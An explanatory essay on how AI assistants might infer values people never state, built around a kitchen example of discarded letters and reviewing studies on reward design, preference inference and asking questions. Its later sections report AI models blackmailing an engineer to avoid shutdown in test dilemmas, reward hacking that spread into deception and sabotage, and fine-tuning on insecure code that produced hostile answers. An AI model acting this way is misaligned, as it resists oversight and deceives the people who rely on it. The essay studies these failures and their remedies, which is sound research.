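The models could usually recognize that a preference didn't apply, but they still used it when they had to write an answer. Their judgments of whether a preference applied were also less accurate when they were told they would have to write an answer afterward.

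A model might do this because it assumes that the user supplied each preference for a reason and wants it used, which would be a form of the teaching assumption. But the models judged the same preferences differently from one version to another, so a belief about why the user supplied them can't by itself explain the change.

Jang and colleagues argue that the cause is a response bias, a general lean toward one answer. They compared the probabilities that models gave to "apply" and "suppress." Telling a model that it would also have to answer the request moved its judgments toward "apply" for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but the model still told them apart about as well as before. The shift remained when they compared this with a version in which the model only had to print a fixed phrase afterward, so having a second task doesn't fully explain it. Subtracting a constant from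 the "apply" score reduced the problem, with little loss of suitable preferences. Reasoning models made similar mistakes, which counts against weak reasoning as the main cause.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the teaching explanation, at least for these fairly small models. It also shows that a model can correctly identify what someone wants without acting on it. When asked, an assistant could say that the owner probably values her letters, and still throw them out while tidying.

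### How rational models expect people to be

A learner that overestimates people's rationality can mistake their slips for preferences, so it matters how rational language models expect people to be.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict human choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were closer to what people did than its predictions of people's choices were.

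They then tested the reverse inference, from what someone chose to what that person likes. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so on this task the model's inferences reflected much the same assumption as a human observer's.

Assuming that people are rational is different from assuming that they are teaching, because a literal human, who isn't trying to teach, can still be perfectly rational. Either assumption could mislead an assistant if the owner recycled letters she hadn't noticed among the junk mail. But if there were no letters on the table, her rationality alone would give the assistant no reason to conclude anything from her not recycling any. To separate the two assumptions, researchers would need to test models on things that a person had no opportunity to choose.

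This study also used models from 2024, so its results are better evidence of a common bias than of its size in current assistants.

### Whether models weigh motives

The teaching assumption also requires the person to be helpful. After the experiment with circles, Wu and colleagues tested whether models take account of a speaker's motives. They described speakers recommending a product or service, and varied how close each speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain. Models without extended reasoning discounted self-interested advice much as people do, with correlations above 0.9 with people's judgments. Models with extended reasoning were less consistent, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87.

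The models did much worse with transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. Their judgments of the products correlated below 0.2 with what a rational listener would conclude from the speaker's motives. They improved when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives, so they had failed partly because they didn't use inferences they were able to make.

An assistant might have similar trouble with a year of someone's emails. If asked, it could correctly say that a calendar entry wasn't written to teach it anything, but it could fail to account for this while searching for clues about what its user wants. These results make that plausible, but the researchers tested whether models detected a reason for distrust, not whether they detected that someone had no intention of teaching.

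Models may also attribute kinder motives to people than humans do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about a physician who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Gemma 4 and four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, attributed to the physician more concern for others, and less desire to harm the colleague, than human participants did.

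In a similar story about an insurance employee, the researchers let Gemma explain his behavior in its own words. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, while people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, the figure for Gemma rose to between 55% and 93%. So the model could recognize malice but rarely suggested it unless the story gave a reason for it.

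This could make a model quicker to assume that someone is helpful, which is part of the teaching assumption. But a helpful person isn't necessarily teaching. The models also weren't uniformly charitable. Gemma rated a silent physician less dutiful and less caring than people did, though the people's ratings can't be treated as the correct answer because the story doesn't reveal the physician's motives.

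The study also gives a reason to be careful about asking models what they assume. Wu and Shi used Gemma's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represented each motive, and compared these estimates with its ratings. The two roughly agreed for malicious motives, but the ratings were much higher for duty and concern for others. If the same is true of beliefs about teaching, asking a model "was this person teaching you?" may not reveal the assumption behind its behavior, so it would be safer to see what the model does with the examples.

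### Training examples that come with a reason

The closest evidence that a stated purpose changes how widely a model generalizes comes from training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to programming, some of them about how AI should treat humans.

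The researchers then kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the same questions.

Bayes' rule is one way to understand the difference. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip insecure code into an answer once in a hundred times, and a malicious one would do so half the time. Each unexplained example shifts the odds toward "malicious" by a factor of fifty. But if the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants would provide it, so the example doesn't shift the odds. Training a model isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule, but the result fits this pattern. Betley and colleagues also suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just the code.

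However, the stated reason explains only why the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code, not why the researchers chose those examples for training. The experiment therefore shows that a stated purpose can limit what a model generalizes, but not that the model believes a teacher selected its data. The model may have learned a simpler rule, to write insecure code only when someone asks for it, which would not change its behavior elsewhere.

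Later work supports an explanation that doesn't involve a teacher. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters, with an added instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't adopt it as a general habit. The same method reduced the broad misbehavior that Betley and colleagues had found.

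Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. They apply the same explanation to the security class. The instruction about Spanish didn't give a purpose or say who had chosen the answers, yet it still limited what the model generalized. This makes the educational reason less likely to have worked by changing the model's beliefs about a teacher.

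The method also works in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes how Anthropic has since also trained models on the reasons for good behavior.

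All of these training experiments measured what models learned from behavior in their examples. The letters raise the question of what a model learns about something its examples leave out. A developer could add a sentence to each record of someone tidying, saying that the person was only clearing up, not giving a lesson. That might stop a model from concluding that people don't care about anything that happened to be missing from the table, but testing this would take a separate experiment with records that differ only in that sentence.

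## Methods for finding values that were never shown

An assistant that doesn't know about the letters does no harm while it washes the dishes, but it can do harm when it pursues a goal that the letters get in the way of, such as a clear table. Researchers have worked out how much harm this can cause, and have proposed several ways for a learner to find a missing value or at least avoid violating it.

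### What happens when a goal leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for a limited resource, such as space or attention, so past a certain point a robot can increase one only by reducing another. The person gives the robot a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world to better meet that goal for as long as it can.

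If the robot eventually settles on one state of the world, every feature missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those features slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which a robot whose goal omits some features a person values will leave that person worse off than when it started. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value relative to what must be given up for it. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If that feature can keep falling, there is no limit to how much worse off the person can end up. The result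 holds regardless of which features the goal includes or how the robot pursues them.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the goal because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes that goal, the overall value to the designer rises, levels off, and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

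In a smaller version, set in a kitchen, the owner cares equally about clear space and keepsakes, and the squares of the two amounts can add up to at most 100. She starts with 6 units of space and 8 of keepsakes, worth 14 to her, but her assistant knows only that she values the space.

| Clear space | Keepsakes | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
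| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the assistant removes things she hardly misses, so she is slightly better off and would have no complaint if she judged it on its first day. Her loss is also limited, because the assistant can't throw out more keepsakes than she has. Under the theorem, harm is unlimited only if things can keep getting worse and the robot keeps optimizing, so an assistant that stops once the table is clear is much less dangerous.

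The robot in this model ignores the missing features without drawing any conclusion about them. A pedagogic learner can end up ignoring the letters too, because they drop out of its goal as its probability that the owner cares about them approaches zero. If a learner keeps some real doubt, the possible loss to the owner still counts against any plan that involves recycling the letters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned feature constant, so that any gain by its stated goal is a real gain for the person. But they acknowledge that it is hard to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the goal. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain before she reacts, and she would do best to switch it off immediately.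 But if the robot doesn't waste resources or change things faster than she can respond, she can make steady progress by directing it toward whatever currently matters most to her. She has to notice what she is losing, though, and an owner who hasn't realized that she treasures her letters won't revise the goal in time.

### Reading the surroundings

A home reflects what the people in it want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this observation into a method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase that is in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she must have been stepping around it.

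The robot starts with a possible reward function for Alice and works out how she would have behaved if she had followed it. It then calculates how likely that behavior was to leave the room in its present state, and adjusts the reward function to make that state as likely as possible. Finally, it combines the result with the goal Alice gave it.

This method treats Alice as a literal human. It also uses something that didn't happen as evidence for a value, whereas a learner that assumes it is being taught would count an absence as evidence against a value.

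Shah and colleagues compared their robot with three others in small simulated rooms. One followed only the stated goal, one also avoided changing anything, and one avoided actions that would make some states of the room unreachable.

| Test | Stated goal only | Avoids change | Keeps states within reach | Reads the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
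| Spare a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no stated goal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replace a train's battery unasked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spare a vase Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that avoided change broke the moving train to keep it in one place. The new method did better until the last test, where Alice's route had never taken her near the vase. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and walked through it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken would have gone past it.

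The robot also had two advantages that a household assistant wouldn't. It knew exactly how the room worked, and the researchers had already put broken vases on its list of things that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reduces the need for the first by having the robot learn a model that predicts the previous state from the current state and the last action. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same idea to a spotless carpet, which a robot can take as evidence that people have been avoiding it. A carpet laid that morning would look just as clean, so the robot also needs to know roughly how long people have had to leave footprints.

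The letters' survival can also be evidence that their owner wants them. Suppose she clears out her old paper every year, always keeping letters she wants and throwing out letters she doesn't care about half the time. The bundle is then 32 times as likely to survive five clear-outs if she wants it as if she doesn't. Even an assistant that had mistaken her tidying for a lesson, and put the probability that she wants the letters at 1/8, would raise it to 32/39, or about 82%. But if the letters had spent those years in a suitcase that nobody opened, the assistant could learn nothing from their survival, as with the vase Alice never went near.

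### Reading instructions in context

Instructions can leave out a value because their writer was thinking of particular situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and for staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that treats her function as a complete description of what she wants may drive into it.

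Their method treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and takes into account where she expected the robot to use it. For each reward function she might really have in mind, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to write the one she wrote:

P(written | wanted) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the written function would serve her true wishes in the places she had in mind, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing reward functions. Those places had no lava, so the written function would have served her equally well whether she feared lava or loved it, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

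Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how listeners infer "not all" from "some of the apples are red." So their robot assumes that Alice chose her words sensibly, which is close to the teaching assumption. It avoids the kitchen mistake because it assumes only that she chose them sensibly for grass and dirt. A learner can assume that people choose their instructions carefully and still conclude nothing from their silence about situations they weren't considering.

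Even when the robot is unsure about the lava, it may drive across if it plans with the average of its beliefs, because the good and bad possibilities may cancel out. The researchers therefore had it judge each route by the lowest score that route received under any of several reward functions it considered plausible. A rule like this also needs a point of comparison. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, for example, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure.

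In simulated tests, the robots had instructions written for maps of dirt and grass, but 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took its instructions literally, even when lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern of sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labeled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot, while the cautious robot had to work out Alice's wishes from the labels instead of the raw readings. Similarly, a household assistant that first sorts everything on the table into crockery, food and rubbish could mislabel the letters as rubbish before it has considered what anyone wants.

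In the kitchen, suppose the owner said "clear the old paper off the table" on a day when the only old paper was junk mail. She would have said this whether or not she wanted to keep letters, so the assistant's probability that she does stays at its prior, say 1/20. Throwing out letters she wants would cause her six units of bother, and leaving out letters she doesn't want would cause half a unit. The expected bother is 0.3 units for throwing letters out and about 0.48 for leaving them, so an assistant that minimizes expected bother throws them out. An assistant that minimizes worst-case bother leaves them, because the most bother that can cause is half a unit rather than six.

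That assistant will also leave every takeaway menu and expired coupon that somebody might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a second pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They also used simulated designers, who made simple, random mistakes. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, later let designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot inferred a single function that made sense of them all. They tested this with real users. The owner would give separate instructions for the kitchen, the desk and the attic, and thinking about the attic might remind her of the letters.

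### Suspecting that the list is incomplete

Both methods work only if the learner's hypotheses include the missing value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that theirs can't be expected to work unless the robot gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one. For instance, a robot that described terrain only by its color probably couldn't represent what Alice wants.

A learner can sometimes tell that its list of hypotheses is too short because someone does something that none of them explains. In the letters example, hypotheses about plates, tables and junk mail explain everything the owner did that morning, so the assistant gets no such hint. It could watch her for a year without seeing anything odd, and would have to suspect a gap without any sign of one.

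The simplest method is to reserve some probability for reasons that aren't on the list. Suppose the assistant can only ask or throw something out, and it loses one point for asking and six for throwing out something she wants. It should then ask whenever the chance that she wants the thing is above one in six. An assistant that reserves a one-in-five chance for unlisted reasons would ask about the letters. It would also ask about an empty egg carton, because it can't use the reserve to work out which unfamiliar things are likely to matter.

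To find values it was never shown, a learner needs candidates, such as the reasons people have for keeping old paper. Language models are a plausible source because they have learned from a great deal of writing by people who kept letters, tax records and their children's drawings. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to look for wishes behind what users say. They built 3,000 examples, each pairing a stated preference with an ambiguous request. Language models playing several experts reasoned about what each user might want and what could go wrong, and another model criticized and scored every step.

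The new method raised the model's accuracy, by one measure, from 23.0% to 84.7% on new cases of the same kind. Ordinary training on examples reached 83.3%, so the more elaborate method added little. On separate questions about preferences that users had stated outright, the new method raised accuracy from 37.5% to 68.8%. So a model can learn to look beyond the literal request. But the users were invented, and the models that built the data supplied their deeper wishes.

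Sirdeshmukh and Wetter asked agents to delete old documents and free up space, a request close to the kitchen one. Under one of their sample scoring rules, an agent passes only if it checks whether files have backups before deleting any. Two reviewers also checked that the hidden requirements in each scenario were expectations people share and not quirks of its author. This makes the test fairer, but a high score shows only that an agent knows what most people want, because the reviewers would probably have rejected a requirement based on an attachment peculiar to one person.

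### Asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to fixing badly written goals. Shah and colleagues suggest that when a robot's inferences conflict with its instructions, it could tell the user and ask. But the form of the question limits what the answer can reveal.

An open question, such as "is there anything here you'd hate to lose?", can reveal a value that isn't on the assistant's list, but only if the owner thinks of the letters, which she may not do if she takes them for granted. Choosing from a list is easier, because recognizing something is easier than recalling it, but the list will include the letters only if the assistant thought of them.

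Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would think of the letters when asked an open question, and a 40% chance that the assistant would include them in a list. Ending the list with "or anything else?" would catch the letters 58% of the time if the two chances are independent. Holding up the bundle and asking about it would work better than either question, since neither she nor the assistant would have to remember the letters.

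A list can also mislead the owner. If the assistant says "I'm going to recycle the flyers, the receipts and the envelopes," she may make the teaching assumption about the assistant, taking the list as the complete plan and concluding that the letters are safe.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the idea of learning from choices. The designer selects a reward function from a set of options, and the robot treats her choice as evidence about what she wants. The options don't have to include her true reward function, but the robot must be able to assign that function a probability. Asking her to choose can therefore narrow down the robot's list of possible values but can't add to it.

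Questions also take up the owner's time. Suppose the assistant comes across 40 unfamiliar things in a month, each with a one-in-forty chance of mattering to her. Asking about them one at a time would cause her 40 units of bother, while throwing them all out would cause six on average, so it shouldn't ask. But if it puts all 40 in a box and she spends three units of bother looking through it, asking is better than throwing them out.

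The box also keeps everything in it recoverable. The owner may sincerely say that the letters can go and regret it a month later. Asking her can't prevent that mistake, but keeping the box until spring might. However, someone who has looked through ten boxes of flyers is likely to dismiss the eleventh without opening it, so the assistant should save the owner's attention for things she couldn't replace.

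### Giving reasons as well as examples

People can also tell a learner why they act as they do. The best recent evidence that this helps comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from pursuing goals unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option about 22% of the time across three such tests.

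The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples made the same good choices but also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from a set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a person faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These situations looked quite different from the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misbehavior. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%, so the improvement depended on the quality of the advice.

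The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and deference to people, which they removed before training, so the answers may have differed in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Their explanation of the original misbehavior is more relevant to missing values. Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and rarely showed the model using software tools. The researchers think that where this training had gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned in its initial training, including stories about AIs that behave badly. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution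 and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

If that explanation is right, the model reverted to its prior on whatever its training left out, as a literal learner would. A pedagogic learner would have treated everything left out as unimportant. This evidence is indirect, since the tests were about misconduct and not any particular person's wishes. But it suggests that how a language model handles a value it wasn't shown may depend more on its prior about people than on any theory of why the value was missing.

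In the kitchen, the owner could put three flyers in the recycling and add, "nobody will ever want to read these again." From that reason, the assistant can learn what separates flyers from letters. If she said "old paper gathers dust," which might be just as true, the assistant would recycle the letters too. A reason helps when it contains the distinction that matters, but people often give the first reason that comes to mind, which may not contain it.

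### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should handle what users leave unsaid. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's understanding of what someone wants. Under the revision, models should also follow relevant social norms by default, which could cover some things users never think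 to say.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behavior, and quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If several principles lead to the same answer, the example can't show which of them should win when they disagree. The owner's tidying has the same problem, since it fits any attitude to old letters.

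Anthropic's constitution also expects Claude to meet unstated standards and to ask when a request is ambiguous. Both companies therefore rely on the model to judge when something is missing. That judgment is the hard part in the case of the letters, because "Clear the old paper off the table" doesn't sound ambiguous. An assistant could follow either document conscientiously and still see nothing to ask about.

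### Three bundles of letters

The method that saves the letters depends on how they got onto the table. Suppose there are three bundles. The owner has kept the first in a kitchen drawer through five clear-outs. The second arrived last week in a box from her late aunt's house. The third was just brought down from the attic in a suitcase she forgot about years ago.

| Method | Kitchen drawer | Aunt's box | Forgotten suitcase |
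|---|---|---|---|
| Read the surroundings | Saves them | No history to read | Survival shows nothing |
| Read the instruction in context and plan for the worst | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Add likely reasons for keeping paper | Flags them | Flags them | Flags them |
| Ask an open question | Only if she doesn't take them for granted | Probably saves them | Probably fails |
| Show her the bundle | Saves them | Saves them | Saves them if she looks properly |
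| Give reasons with the examples | Depends on the reason | Depends on the reason | Depends on the reason |

Planning for the worst protects all three bundles, but the table never gets cleared. Adding likely reasons makes this caution practical, because the assistant can recycle the egg carton and keep the letters. It then has something specific to show the owner. Each of these steps would be weak alone. An assistant that knows why people keep letters may still recycle them, just as the models that could recognize an unsuitable preference still used it.

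The combination also works only if the assistant has not ruled out the letters by treating the owner's tidying as a complete lesson. The first bundle's history might be enough to reverse that judgment, but the other two bundles have no such history.

### Inventing values and prying

A learner that looks for hidden values will sometimes infer values the person doesn't hold. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user is uncomfortable sharing her real-time location but wants a way to keep her family updated. A model might suggest a service that sends her family her location when she arrives. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because they think she really wants privacy and control over her own story. She may want that, but she objected only to live tracking, so a message on arrival may be exactly what she had in mind.

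The robot in the apple test also acted on an inferred goal when it saw two apples in a basket and went to pick more. This happened to be what the researchers wanted, but Alice might have wanted only two. Shah and colleagues themselves question whether a robot should do this, since it could work on a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

Small errors of this kind can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example in which a learned reward function slightly rewards a step on the way to a goal. A program that maximizes its average reward under this function stays at that step and never reaches the goal. If the owner stacks her post before sorting it, an assistant that concludes she likes stacks could keep stacking the post and never sort it.

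Finding out what someone values can also involve going through their belongings. The assistant could learn a lot about its owner by looking through her drawers, and more by reading the letters, but she may not want it to read them. It can usually see enough without opening them. A ribbon and an old postmark reveal very little, but they are reason enough to ask. Sometimes she may not want a household device even to ask whether she still wants her ex-husband's letters, and that may be why she never mentioned them.

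Results from Shah and colleagues suggest one way to limit these risks. When their robot overestimated how long Alice had been in the room, it still worked out what to avoid, but it got worse at inferring which tasks she would want done. An assistant could therefore let a guess about hidden values stop it from doing something, but wait for an instruction before acting on the guess in any other way. It would then save the letters without starting work for a hobby the owner doesn't have. This approach would fail when doing nothing is harmful, for instance if the assistant held back an unpaid bill because it looked like something the owner might want to keep.
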